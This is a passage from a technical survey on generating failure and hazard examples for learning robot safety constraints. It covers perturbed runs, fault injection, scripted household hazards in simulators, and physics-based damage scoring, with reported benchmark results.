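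Combining simulated failures with edited real recordings works well for detecting task failures. Pacaud and colleagues trained a VLM, also called Guardian, and tested it on three unseen benchmarks of real footage. When trained on simulated failures alone, it scored 69%, 72% and 66%, which was slightly worse on one benchmark and clearly worse on another than the same model without training on failures. When the edited real recordings were added, it scored 78%, 83% and 85%.

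The kinds of failure Guardian misses matter more for safety than its average accuracy. It detected 96% of execution failures in which nothing had changed and 86% of those in which the gripper had not closed, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object and left it in the wrong place or state. This last group includes hazards such as a cup left on a keyboard, whereas a gripper that stays open near a cup rarely causes harm.

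Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, wanted runs in which objects actually collide and fall. They divide pick-and-place tasks into five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and disturb particular phases in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator from NVIDIA:

- **Collision:** the motion planner runs with collision avoidance switched off, so the arm takes a path through the table or an object.
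- **Miss:** the target of the grasp shifts, and the gripper closes on air.
- **Fall:** random rotations during the move phase shake the object out of the gripper.
- **Jitter:** small random noise in the joints at every time step makes the motion unsteady.
- **Recover:** the robot collides first, then plans a clear path and finishes the task.

With the unperturbed successes, this gives 12,481 simulated runs, including 2,511 collisions and 2,295 falls. The collisions come closest to the examples needed to learn a safety constraint. An arm that has lost only its collision avoidance still heads efficiently for the goal, so it behaves like a competent robot that ignores one rule. In the cup scene, such an arm might drive straight into the laptop's open screen. The shortcuts that constraint inference constructs are similar.

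Fang and colleagues, though, label every moment of a run by progress, with a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the task advances and drops after a collision or a fall. They did this to train a model that predicts the score, and its average error rose from 0.081 to 0.131 when it was trained without the failures. But a cup that falls halfway to the coaster gets much the same scores whatever it lands on.

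Their filter also removes some runs that would be valuable for safety. It accepts a collision run only if the robot fails to lift the object, so it would reject a run in which the arm hits the laptop and still delivers the cup. Only the 255 recovery runs, 2% of the total, are designed to reach the goal after a collision.

An engineer can also keep the robot's motion the same and change the simulated physics. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark for robots in chemistry laboratories, alters properties such as friction, mass and viscosity during the simulation so that a grasp fails. A household equivalent would be reducing the friction on a cup's handle, as if it were wet.

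### Breaking the robot

*Fault injection* means deliberately breaking a simulated robot's joints, sensors or gripper during a run. Doing this to a real robot is possible but less practical. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), researchers locked one joint of a real arm while a VLA policy tried to pick up and place a bowl, and the policy failed in every trial. They tested only two of the joints, one at a time, because faults in the others often made the task nearly impossible or put the robot at risk.

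Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, built FailBench to study such faults in MuJoCo. It provides household scenes, several robots and motion planners, and a program that injects faults. Their catalogue has 19 faults, which either strike at once or develop over time:

| Part of the robot | Instant faults | Gradual faults |
|---|---|---|
| Joints and motors | Complete shutdown, limited range, stuck joint | Loose joint, partial loss of control, slow deterioration, extra friction |
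| Sensors | Dropout, dead zone | Noise, drifting bias, delay, wrong scale |
| Gripper | Complete failure, stuck open or closed | Weak grip |
| Power | Power loss | Worn battery, voltage drop |

Each fault has four levels of severity (minor, moderate, severe and critical) and can be temporary or permanent. It can begin at any point in the run and affect one joint, several or the whole robot. FailBench changes the simulator's parameters, such as the strength of a motor or the limits of a joint, and the physics engine computes what happens next. A weakened grip may still hold a cup, but if the shoulder motor shuts down, the whole arm drops onto the table with whatever it was carrying. FailBench then records where things touch and with how much force.

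Nguyen and colleagues separate the failure from its consequences more clearly than the other generators do. They assume that some failures will happen anyway and ask what each one would hit. They divide the robot into parts that can do harm: its body, the object it carries and, if that object is a container, the contents. For a robot part r, an object or person e in the room, and a state x,

impact = P(x, e, r | failure) × S(e, r).

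P is the probability that r harms e if the robot fails in state x, and S is the severity of that harm. Hot coffee would have a higher S than iced water. A planner adds up the impacts over all parts, objects and time steps, multiplies the sum by a weight w, and adds the result to the cost of the motion. It then looks for the trajectory with the lowest total.

P is calculated from two boxes, one around the robot part and one around the object, both viewed from above. It is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the area of the smaller box, provided that the robot part is above the object or level with it. Nguyen and colleagues write this as the larger of two ratios, which is equivalent. For a cup 8 cm across and a laptop with a severity of 10, P is 0.5 and the impact is 5 when half of the cup is over the laptop. The impact is 10 when the whole cup is over the laptop and zero when the cup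 is 1 cm to the side, although a cup dropped there would very probably splash the keyboard.

To test the formula, Nguyen and colleagues had a simulated arm pick up one object and place it on another, along four different trajectories. Red objects nearby had a severity of 10 and white ones a severity of 2. The researchers simulated each trajectory 60 times with a 25% chance of failure per run, and a failure meant the robot dropped its load at a random moment. The weight w was 1.

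| Trajectory | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Total cost | Observed safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest and the most dangerous trajectory, but it badly underestimated how much they differ. For trajectory 2 it predicted 0.430, while the simulations gave 5.6, 13 times as much. Because of this error, a planner would choose trajectory 2, which has a total cost 0.012 lower than trajectory 3, the next lowest. The observed harm would be 14 times as high as with trajectory 3.

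Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the complexity of real failures and note that their model uses only geometry. A dropped object can bounce, roll or knock over its neighbour, and the overlap of two boxes doesn't account for any of this. The numbers fit that explanation. Severity averaged 5.6 over all runs, but only about a quarter of them included a drop, so the average per drop was roughly 22. That is more than twice the severity of the worst single object, so the load probably hit several things, or the simulation counted some contacts more than once. Each average also rests on only about 15 drops at random moments, so a few unlucky ones could have changed it a lot.

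Nguyen and colleagues tested only dropped objects, not a collapsing arm, a faulty sensor or a spilled liquid, although the formula can account for the contents of a container. They also set the severities by hand. In a home, someone or something would have to decide how much worse it is to hit the laptop than the fruit bowl.

### Letting a weak policy fail

Edits and faults produce only the failures that somebody thought of. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of FailGen and suggest running trained policies in simulation and collecting their failures. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with policies that are still in training. Training software regularly saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Early checkpoints have learned roughly what to do but not how to do it reliably. *WorldGuide* runs them in a simulator and keeps the runs that an automatic check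 marks as incomplete.

They combine these with failures from perturbed simulations, in which objects start in the wrong place, noise disturbs the commands, or the robot skips a precondition such as lining up before it grasps. The perturbations produce coarse, obvious mistakes, while the unfinished policies produce runs that look almost exactly like successes until the gripper misses, takes the wrong object or lets go too early. For the LIBERO tasks, they used 2,000 failed trajectories and 2,000 successful ones.

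Liu and colleagues use this data to train a *world model*, which predicts future states from the present state and the robot's actions. They pair each stretch of a successful run with the most similar-looking stretch of a failed one. Both must come from the same task and about the same point in it, close to the moment when the failure began, which a VLM estimates from the video. During training, a penalty pushes the model's predictions for the two stretches apart until they differ by a set margin. The finished world model then guides the training of the robot's policy.

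The improvement depended on the pairing. On 12 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in tidy scenes, the original policy succeeded 80.1% of the time, and the full method raised this to 85.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead paired successes with random failures of the same task, the rate was 78.3%, below that of the original policy. Random pairs differ in layout and timing, so the model can tell them apart without learning what went wrong. A classifier for a safety constraint can make the same mistake. If all the spills happen in one kitchen and all the safe runs in another, it can learn to recognize the kitchen instead of the spill.

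Matched pairs of this kind would suit constraint learning very well if they differed in harm, for instance if the cup passed just beside the laptop in one run and just above it in the other. The pairs in *WorldGuide* differ instead in whether the robot completed the task, so the model learns to recognize states that precede a task failure. Liu and colleagues call these "dangerous states", but many are harmless, such as a gripper closing on air.

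Collecting and annotating these failures also takes a lot of time, which Liu and colleagues name as the main limitation. The gain on real hardware was small. In 60 trials with tight tolerances, the new policy succeeded 11 times, and the two policies they compared it with succeeded 7 times each.

### The same slip over carpet and over a laptop

Suppose FailGen's slip edit opens the gripper while the cup is over a carpet. In a second copy of the run, the same edit opens it 30 steps later, when the cup is over the laptop. The cup drops the same way in both runs and never reaches the coaster. A task-completion check records one failure for each run, even though the first only wets the carpet and the second may ruin the laptop.

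If both runs enter the training data as negative examples, their clearest common feature is that the gripper opened. A classifier could easily learn that letting go of a cup is unsafe, and a robot with that constraint would never put one down. The classifier would learn nothing about carrying water over electronics, because the run over the carpet has the same label.

The way out is to replay each perturbed run and check it for harm, separately from the goal. This takes three steps:

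1. **Replay the run without the perturbation.** *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection system for robots that plan with language models, insists on such a matched baseline. Without one, a slippery block that falls out of the gripper is easy to confuse with a mistake in the plan. In the cup scene, the baseline shows whether the laptop would have got wet anyway.
2. **Replay it with the perturbation, in a simulator that can represent the harm.** The cup has to contain water, and the simulator needs a damage formula that relates water on the keyboard to a broken laptop.
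3. **Record the harm and the task result as two labels.** This includes the runs that reached the goal. FailGen and *WorldGuide* select their failures by task result, so a cup that arrives on its coaster after splashing the keyboard would not be among them.

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) shifted, rotated or mistimed grasps in 62,125 simulated runs. They recorded what the robot did separately from whether the object was pushed, tilted, dropped or held, because the same change to a grasp can have different results. Their labels do not cover damage, but a label for it could easily be added.

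Unless a perturbed run is replayed in a simulator, researchers have to guess its outcome. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models, halves the commands to a robot's hand from 40% of the way through a run and states that the object "should slip during transport". A full cup might slip, but a sponge could well stay in the hand. Rendering perturbed actions as video instead of simulating them, as in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026), requires further programs to screen out implausible results.

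With a harm check in place, an engineer can simulate slips to find where the danger is. In the earlier example, the direct path across the table has ten cells, three of them over the laptop. The engineer replays the run ten times and drops the cup in a different cell each time. The three drops over the keyboard damage the laptop, and drops in the cells next to it may also damage it by splashing. The other drops only wet the table. Unlike a counterfactual shortcut, each replay labels one particular place. The method doesn't need a demonstrator who knew about the hazard, but it does need a simulated laptop that water can damage. It also finds only the harm caused by dropping the cup, so a cup of hot coffee that steams up a camera lens or scalds a hand on the way would need a different test.

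### How large the perturbation should be

The size of each edit largely determines whether the result is a success, an accident or an absurd failure. Suppose an edit shifts the grasp on an 8 cm wide cup. If the shift is 5 mm, the fingers still close around the cup and nothing changes. At 4 cm, a finger may come down on the rim and tip the cup over. At 15 cm, the gripper misses the cup entirely. The harm is greatest at intermediate sizes, so increasing the perturbation until the task fails reliably can overshoot the dangerous range.

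Changes are often too small to cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues labelled only 13,577 of their 62,125 runs, about 22%, as failure-related. Fang and colleagues found that a perturbed grasp sometimes still catches the object, and they discard such runs so that no success is labelled a "miss". But their check for a miss also requires that the object has hardly moved or turned, so the program also discards and retries a run in which the shifted grasp knocks a cup over. This keeps the categories clean for training a model of task progress, but it removes runs that are worth keeping for teaching safety.

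Measuring the effect of the change on the object is better than measuring the size of the change. Zhao and colleagues count an object as moved if it shifts by more than a tenth of its width for three observations in a row, and they keep this threshold between 4 mm and 12 mm. For the 8 cm cup, the threshold would be 8 mm. A full cup probably needs a stricter threshold for tilt, since theirs for turning and tilting is never below 10 degrees, and a cup filled to the brim spills before that.

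Changes that are too large produce failures that robots rarely have. A trained policy hardly ever reaches 15 cm to the side of a cup it can see clearly. A detector trained on such runs will do well on them but may still miss smaller errors, such as a finger on the cup's rim. Researchers mostly choose the size of the changes by judgement. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which tests whether policies can recover from recorded failures, moves objects by at most 2 cm so that the scene stays close to the original failure. *VPTwin* (2026), which simulates a robot's plan to predict its outcome, varies the position of objects by 1 to 5 mm. A VLM suggested that range, and nobody measured how far objects are really out of place.

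Pacaud and colleagues made one of the few attempts to compare synthetic failures with a policy's own. They ran a policy on 92 RLBench tasks, sorted three failed runs per task by hand, and found a mix of failure types similar to the one in their synthetic data. This supports their choice of categories but doesn't show that their synthetic errors are the right size, because a grasp that misses by 1 cm and one that misses by 10 cm count as the same type. The policy also ran in the simulator, so the comparison leaves out failures that occur only on physical robots.

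The timing of a deviation matters as much as its distance. A random jerk rarely spills anything before the robot reaches the cup, but it can empty the cup while the robot is carrying it. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains a model to judge a robot's progress from video, spreads random deviations over entire runs in RoboCasa kitchens, so some of its failures occur after a good grasp, when the robot can drop what it is holding.

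With unfinished policies, engineers don't have to choose how far to perturb a run, but they do have to choose which checkpoint to use. A robot running a very early checkpoint flails in ways that a finished robot never would, and one running a late checkpoint seldom fails. To choose perturbations in a more principled way, engineers could measure how far the grasps of the robot that will work in the home land from their targets, draw most of the perturbations from that range, and add extra ones around the size at which the cup begins to tip.

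Whether a perturbation is too large to be realistic depends on its cause. A hand that strays 15 cm is implausible as a grasping error but normal for an arm whose shoulder motor has just shut down. One advantage of injecting the fault into the motor, as FailBench does, is that the engineer chooses only what breaks and how badly, and the simulator's physics determines how far the hand moves.

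## Scripting hazards in household simulators

Perturbing a run shows what happens when the robot makes a mistake, such as letting a cup slip. But many household accidents can happen without a mistake. A robot can water a plant without missing the pot and still put somebody at risk if there is a power strip next to the plant. A designer who knows about such a hazard can script it directly into a simulated home.

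A *scripted hazard* is a danger that a designer or a language model places in a simulated scene by rule. Researchers have written hundreds of them, mostly to test whether robot planning models detect the danger. These test scenes only give the robot an opportunity to cause harm, so getting negative examples from them takes further work.

### A plant beside a power strip

A hazard template specifies the class of hazard, the objects it needs and the action that triggers it. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates scenes from templates like this. The example below is a watering task whose safety condition follows a rule in *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) about water and electrical appliances.

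| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard class | Electric shock |
| Objects | Jug of water, potted plant, power strip |
| Starting scene | The jug is full and the power strip lies next to the plant |
| Instruction | "Water the plant" |
| Task goal | The soil in the pot is wet |
| Triggering action | Pouring from the jug into the pot |
| Safety condition | No electrical device is next to the plant when the pouring starts |

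A program that populates a scene needs data on which objects can fill which role. In Zhan and colleagues' database, experts have tagged object types with properties such as "liquid", "sophisticated electronics" or "dangerous appliance". Their rules name these properties instead of specific objects, so if a room contains water, oil, a computer and a television, the rule "do not put a liquid next to sophisticated electronics" becomes four rules, one for each combination.

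The simulator then carries out the robot's plan and a program checks the condition. The watering task can end in several ways:

- **Safe:** the robot moves the power strip to another table and then waters the plant.
- **Unsafe:** the robot waters the plant with the power strip still beside it.
- **Unsafe, then tidied up:** the robot waters the plant first and moves the power strip afterwards.

The robot reaches the goal every time, so a task-completion check would record three successes. The room also looks exactly the same after the last ending as after the safe one.

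The safety condition is a stand-in for harm. The designer counts pouring water next to a power strip as a violation, even though the simulator does not model electricity and all the water may land in the pot. This makes the labels consistent and easy to produce, but if the rule is wrong, every label that depends on it may be wrong too.

### When to check for a violation

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) checks the scene after the plan has finished. It contains 750 tasks in AI2-THOR, 450 hazardous and 300 safe controls. GPT-4 drafted the tasks from a list of the objects in the scene and the actions available to the robot, and the researchers reviewed them. Five of the ten hazard types threaten people (fire, electric shock, explosion, poisoning and slipping), and the other five threaten property (spills, breakages, misused appliances, damaged furniture and damage to small items).

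In most of the hazardous tasks, the harm is the goal. For example, a robot is told to "Break the vase", and it succeeds if the simulator then lists the vase as broken. Because success is also the safety violation, a robot that can't find the vase looks safe. CoELA, one of the planning systems that Yin and colleagues tested, refused none of the explicitly hazardous tasks but carried out only 16% of them because it was bad at planning.

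The final check also depends on which states AI2-THOR tracks. It has no "wet" state, so when a task involves pouring water, GPT-4 reads the robot's plan and judges whether it would have worked. People agreed with these judgements about 90% of the time. But a plan that GPT-4 judges likely to wet a laptop is a much weaker training example than a simulation in which water lands on the laptop.

Many of the hazards are also very simple. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, a 2026 paper that audited the 210 kitchen tasks, found that about 45% of the hazardous situations came from obvious single steps, mainly throwing, breaking, dirtying or dropping something. A robot hardly needs simulated examples to learn not to smash a vase. The audit also lists dangers that AI2-THOR cannot represent, including some involving raw meat or children.

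Lu and colleagues check at particular moments during the run instead. They started from the activities in BEHAVIOR-1K. GPT-4o proposed safety principles for the scenes, and people removed those that were too rare or too hard to simulate, leaving 30. GPT-4o then looked for existing hazards in each task, and the researchers added objects to create others, such as a bottle of oil on top of a stove. This gave 161 scenarios with 388 risks.

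Each risk has a trigger, an action that activates the check. For 24.2% of the risks, a condition must hold before the trigger. For example, the robot must move the power strip before it waters the plant, and checking at the trigger catches a robot that waters first and moves the strip later. For the other 75.8%, the robot must do something after the trigger, such as turning off the stove it has used.

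GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after an action but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. When Lu and colleagues gave it the exact conditions, the second figure rose to 94.1%, so the model could follow the rules but rarely identified them in time on its own. Newer models would probably score better. The failures are the useful part for generating training data, because nearly half of GPT-4o's runs reached the goal but broke a rule on the way, a combination that most failure generators leave out.

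### A lit candle and a towel

Zhan and colleagues check every moment of a run. They created 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, covering 75 of its 115 types of object, and wrote the safety rules in temporal logic. One of them is:

G(ON(Candle) → NOT(CLOSE(Candle, FLAMMABLES)))

G means "at every moment of the run", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be true". CLOSE means within 0.5 m. The rule is therefore that a lit candle must always be more than 0.5 m from anything flammable. An unlit candle may touch a towel, and a lit one may stand 60 cm away from it. The robot breaks the rule if it carries a lit candle within 0.5 m of the towel, even for a single step.

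This rule is easy to write in the form c(x) ≤ 0. Let d(x) be the distance from the candle to the nearest flammable object. While the candle is lit, c(x) = 0.5 − d(x), which matches the rule except when d(x) is exactly 0.5. The constraint doesn't apply while the candle is unlit.

Other rules use the operator F, which means "at some point from now on". For example, G(ON(stove) → F(OFF(stove))) requires that whenever the stove is on, the robot later turns it off. A program can check this rule only at the end of the run.

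The candle rule was very hard to follow. GPT-5 planned 20 tasks that involved placing a lit candle in a bathroom, and none of the 100 resulting runs was both successful and safe. In one run, the controller that turned the plan into movements carried the lit candle straight past a towel because it had no representation of the danger.

Zhan and colleagues then added a safeguard that put the candle out whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. It helped when the object was directly in front of the robot, but most of the candle tasks still failed. The towel was often outside the camera's view, and the safeguard didn't prevent other violations, such as collisions with open doors. Putting the candle out would also defeat the purpose of a task that needed its light.

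### The same movement with a different meaning

If every unsafe scene in a training set contains a knife and none of the safe scenes do, a classifier can get every label right just by detecting knives. A robot that uses this classifier will refuse to slice bread. Matched pairs of safe and unsafe examples are meant to prevent this by keeping the scene and the motion as similar as possible and changing only what makes the action dangerous.

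Yin and colleagues' safe controls are an early version of the idea. In one pair, the robot puts an egg in the microwave and switches it on, which could make the egg explode, while in the safe version it does the same with a potato. Other pairs match less closely. The safe counterpart of "Break the shower glass" is "Open the shower door", so a learner could tell them apart by the verb alone.

The controls also help distinguish caution from incompetence. Let θ be the probability that an agent completes a safe task and α the probability that it notices the danger in a hazardous task it hasn't refused. Yin and colleagues assume the two are independent and both kinds of task are equally difficult. The agent then completes a hazardous task with probability θ(1 − α). A system called ProgPrompt completed 69% of the safe tasks and 51% of the hazardous ones. The difference of 18 percentage points is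 their estimate of how often it could have caused the harm but avoided it. Dividing 0.18 by 0.69 gives an α of about 0.26.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests VLA policies on much more closely matched pairs, called twins. The robot inserts an object into a harmless slot in one twin and into an electrical socket in the other. In another pair, it places a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The 51 hazardous tasks also include pouring water on a laptop.

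Chen and colleagues trained four VLA policies on safe demonstrations alone, 100 for each of ten tasks. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the unsafe versions of those tasks. The strongest policy, π₀, completed 36% of the safe versions and 33% of the unsafe ones. This is direct evidence that safe demonstrations can teach a robot a skill without teaching it where not to use that skill.

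Even when a safe scene and an unsafe scene are nearly identical, a model can learn the wrong rule for telling them apart. Chen and colleagues contrast handing a baby a toy with handing a baby a knife. The motion is the same, but the model can still separate the two scenes perfectly by checking whether a knife is visible. The training data also needs a safe scene with a knife in it, such as one where the robot puts the knife in a drawer.

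*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026) varies the hazard and the action separately. In one risky scene, the robot is about to water a plant on a windowsill directly above a power strip. In one safe variant, the robot moves the power strip instead of watering the plant. In another, it waters the plant, but there is no power strip. A classifier that reacts only to power strips or only to watering would mislabel one of the safe variants. To label all three scenes correctly, it has to learn that the combination is dangerous.

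They make these changes in a scene graph, a list of objects and relations such as "power strip, beneath, plant pot". They remove a hazard by deleting its entries, which is easier to control than rewriting a description. Some scenes also contain a second hazard, such as an unstable table, so that different actions are dangerous for different reasons. The training set has 15,100 image-action pairs, about half of them risky.

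However, an image generator produced the pictures, and nobody simulated the actions. GPT-5.1 checked that each picture showed the intended arrangement, but the script determines whether the action counts as risky. Choi and colleagues use the set to train a model to veto proposed steps. It contains no trajectories that could teach a robot how close to the power strip it may pour.

### From a test to a set of negative examples

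A constraint learner needs runs in which the violation happens, but the runs included in benchmarks are often safe ones. For every IS-Bench task, human annotators carried out a reference plan in the simulator to confirm that the task had a safe solution. Like other recordings of good behaviour, these demonstrations don't show violations.

An engineer could fairly easily turn a reference plan into a violation by deleting the protective step and running the rest. Without "move the power strip", the watering plan breaks a rule but differs from the safe plan by a single step. The planners' own mistakes are another source of violations. Zhan and colleagues ran each of their 211 scenes five times per model. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 67.8% of runs but did so safely in only 51.7%, so about 170 runs completed the task and broke a rule.

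To make policies safer, Chen and colleagues generated runs in which the simulated robot receives a dangerous instruction, begins the task, approaches the object and then returns to its starting position. They mixed these refusals with an equal number of safe demonstrations. After training on this mix, π₀'s success rate fell from 33% to 4% on the unsafe versions of the tasks and stayed at 36% on the safe ones. On a real arm, with a soft doll in place of the baby and a disconnected power strip, the success rate on unsafe tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%.

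The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in twins that looked and sounded alike, including the one with the baby. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies had partly learned surface patterns. Refusals are also not the kind of negative examples needed here, because the robot stops before it enters the unsafe set.

**Labels for each time step.** As with the inferred shortcuts, one label for a whole run is too coarse. HazardArena records the first time step at which each of three events occurs:

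1. *Attempt*: the robot's hand comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
2. *Commit*: the hand or the object it carries enters a region from which the harm is about to happen.
3. *Success*: the simulator registers the dangerous task as complete.

When the task is to pour water on a laptop, the commit region is the space above the laptop, much like the column of air that Brunke and colleagues built from camera data. π₀ completed 33% of the unsafe tasks but reached the commit stage in 61%, so labels based on the final outcome would mark many near misses as safe. A safety filter also needs labels for the states just before the commit region, where the robot can no longer stop in time.

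Risks that require a later action are harder to label. By the percentages Lu and colleagues give, only about 94 of their 388 risks have a condition that must hold before a particular step. A robot that leaves the stove on does nothing wrong by switching it on, and may do nothing wrong until it walks away. To express this as a constraint on states, an engineer has to add information to the state, such as whether the robot has finished cooking.

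The label can also depend on something outside the robot's current view. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced IS-Bench's five fixed cameras with one on the robot. In a watering task, a power strip had been in view earlier but was out of view by the time the robot poured. The "unsafe" label is correct, but the picture shows only a robot watering a plant, so a classifier trained on single pictures would wrongly learn that watering a plant is unsafe. The paper's planner, which keeps a record of objects seen earlier, completed 59% of tasks safely, compared with 17% for a planner that was only prompted to assess risks first.

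When a hazard is already written as a rule, checking the rule against the simulator's own record of the scene is much more reliable than having a language model read and label the runs. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to label runs, it recognized 95% of the safe ones but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong part.

If a template always places the power strip to the left of the plant, a robot may learn that the right side is safe. Lu and colleagues sample several starting layouts, and Choi and colleagues add harmless objects to their scenes. Both methods help with new arrangements of a known hazard, but not with hazards that nobody thought of.

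*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) describes a way to depend less on the designer's imagination. The researchers ran several planning systems on ordinary household tasks in the simulators BEHAVIOR-1K and VirtualHome, collected the tasks in which hazards arose, and gave these to language models as examples for writing more. The collection therefore starts from mistakes that planners make, but only those the simulators can represent.

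More variation can't correct the rule used to label the examples. If all the labels come from a radius of 0.5 m, a perfect learner will learn a radius of 0.5 m, whether or not a candle can set fire to a towel at that distance. Developers train a robot on the constraint instead of programming it because the simulator has an exact list of the objects in the room, with their positions and states, while a robot in a real home has only its sensors. Scripted examples can teach the robot to recognize a danger in camera images, but only if someone has already described that danger.

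### Switching on and keeping away

SafeAgentBench gives the robot 17 possible actions and IS-Bench gives it 18, such as "open", "pour" and "switch on". Each action is a complete step, and a built-in routine carries out the movement. This suits rules such as "do not switch on the microwave while there is metal inside", because the robot makes one decision, which can be checked for safety against the simulator's list of objects.

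A rule such as "keep the candle away from the towel" applies at every point along the robot's path, but a plan that reads "pick up the candle, put it on the shelf" doesn't include the path. The safety filter that Brunke and colleagues use also depends on how close the hand is to the danger. A condition such as "next to" is only true or false, so examples labelled with it give the filter no warning until the robot is already too close.

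Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that a plan's steps can leave out much of what makes a task unsafe. Claude Opus 4.7 produced plans that were both successful and safe 87.7% of the time in VirtualHome, where the check covers only the steps, but 41.2% of the time in AI2-THOR, where it also covers the movements. The tasks were different, so movement doesn't explain the whole gap, but they attribute much of the unsafe behaviour to details such as the coordinates the model chose and to controllers with no safety checks of their own.

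Researchers who want to test both levels have had to combine separate tools. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) uses the risk conditions from IS-Bench for planning and VLA-Arena for arm movements. VLA-Arena extends LIBERO with conditions for counting unsafe behaviour as a cost.

Of the collections described here, HazardArena comes closest to supplying examples of where a robot arm must not go, because it records continuous movements and defines its commit regions in space. But those regions were chosen by hand. A robot that tips a mug just outside the region above a laptop doesn't count as reaching the commit stage, even if the water would splash onto the keyboard in a real kitchen.

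## Computing spills, collisions and breakage from physics

A designer who draws a region above a laptop decides in advance which pours count as harmful. With a physics simulator, the designer can instead simulate the pour, measure how much water reaches the keyboard and label the run by the result. But the simulator supplies only forces, temperatures and the positions of the water. To turn a contact force, which FailBench also records, into a label, somebody has to decide how much force the object can take, and that decision matters more than the rest of the calculation.

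### Health points

OopsieVerse, the most general attempt so far, has two parts. DamageSim is a plug-in that computes damage inside an existing simulator, and OopsieBench is a set of 32 household tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa. Balaji and colleagues designed most of the tasks to have a tempting shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage, and a slower strategy that avoids the damage.

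DamageSim gives every tracked object, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. If an object has several rigid parts, each part has its own value and the lowest one counts, so a laptop with a smashed screen is broken even if its base is fine. At every time step, DamageSim subtracts mechanical, thermal and fluid damage, and health never rises again. If a robot splashes the laptop and then wipes it dry, the laptop's health stays lower, whereas a check of only the final scene might miss the damage.

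Mechanical damage starts from the contact forces on a part. DamageSim splits each force into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of the first kind to get F∥ and the sizes of the second kind to get F⊥. Then

load = α F∥ + β F⊥

mechanical damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0).

F∥ is large in knocks and drops, which change an object's motion suddenly. F⊥ is large when something squeezes an object or presses it against a surface. The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each. E is the load the object can take without damage, and Λ is the number of health points it loses for every newton above E. The formula adds the sizes of the forces, so opposing forces don't cancel. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of a glass with 8 N each contribute 16 N.

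Thermal damage depends on the object's temperature T:

- Λ_hot × (T − T_hot) if T is above T_hot
- Λ_cold × (T_cold − T) if T is below T_cold
- zero in between.

The object tolerates temperatures from T_cold to T_hot, and the two Λs set how fast it loses health outside that range. For the laptop, Balaji and colleagues use limits of −20 °C and 50 °C and a Λ of 0.1, so a laptop at 60 °C loses one point of health per step.

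Fluid damage depends on the number of liquid particles n that are touching a part:

fluid damage = Λ_fluid × max(n − C, 0).

C is the number of particles that can stay on the part indefinitely without damaging it. The laptop has C = 20 and Λ_fluid = 5. With 24 particles on the keyboard, it loses 20 health points per step and has none left after five steps.

None of the formulas includes the length of a time step, so if a robot squeezes something slightly too hard for one second, a simulation with 120 steps per second subtracts twice as much health as one with 60. Anyone who changes the step size or moves the settings to another simulator has to tune them again.

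### A wine glass and a steel pan

Suppose a robot arm knocks a wine glass sideways, with F∥ = 18 N and F⊥ = 4 N. These forces are invented, but the glass has the settings Balaji and colleagues use: α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 15 N and Λ = 100. The load is 18 + 0.5 × 4 = 20 N, which is 5 N above E, so the damage is 100 × 5 = 500 points. The glass had only 100 points, so it is destroyed.

Now suppose the arm knocks a steel pan just as hard, and the pan has the invented settings α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 200 N and Λ = 1. The load is again 20 N, far below the threshold E, so the pan loses no health. A load of 210 N would reduce its health by 10 points.

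The next table keeps the knock on the glass the same and raises the threshold. In their imitation-learning tests, Balaji and colleagues count a completed run as safe if every object's health stays above 95.

| Threshold E for the glass | Damage from the 20 N load | Health afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N | 500 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 19 N | 100 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 19.9 N | 10 | 90 | Unsafe |
| 19.96 N | 4 | 96 | Safe |
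| 20 N | 0 | 100 | Safe |

Raising the threshold by a third changes the simulated result from a shattered glass to an undamaged one. Almost all of this change happens within the last newton, because Λ is so large. For fragile objects, the health value is therefore nearly binary, and E determines whether the object ends up broken or intact.

Balaji and colleagues set these thresholds by hand, and some seem inconsistent. The beer bottle and the wine glass each have a threshold of 15 N, while the wine bottle and the water glass each have 50 N. The knock in the example would therefore break a beer bottle but not a water glass. Real beer bottles are surely tougher than that. Balaji and colleagues describe the settings as a user-editable proxy for unsafe interactions, which is reasonable for a research tool. But a robot that learned a constraint from these labels would handle beer bottles much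 more gently than water glasses.

### Training with the damage score

Balaji and colleagues first tested whether the score could improve demonstrations. People steered a simulated robot through five tasks, with live health bars on the screen half the time. A policy trained on all the demonstrations completed the Wipe Countertop task every time, but only 35% of its runs were safe. The unsafe runs were much less serious than getting a laptop wet, because only the robot can lose health in this task, through wear from pressing too hard on the counter.

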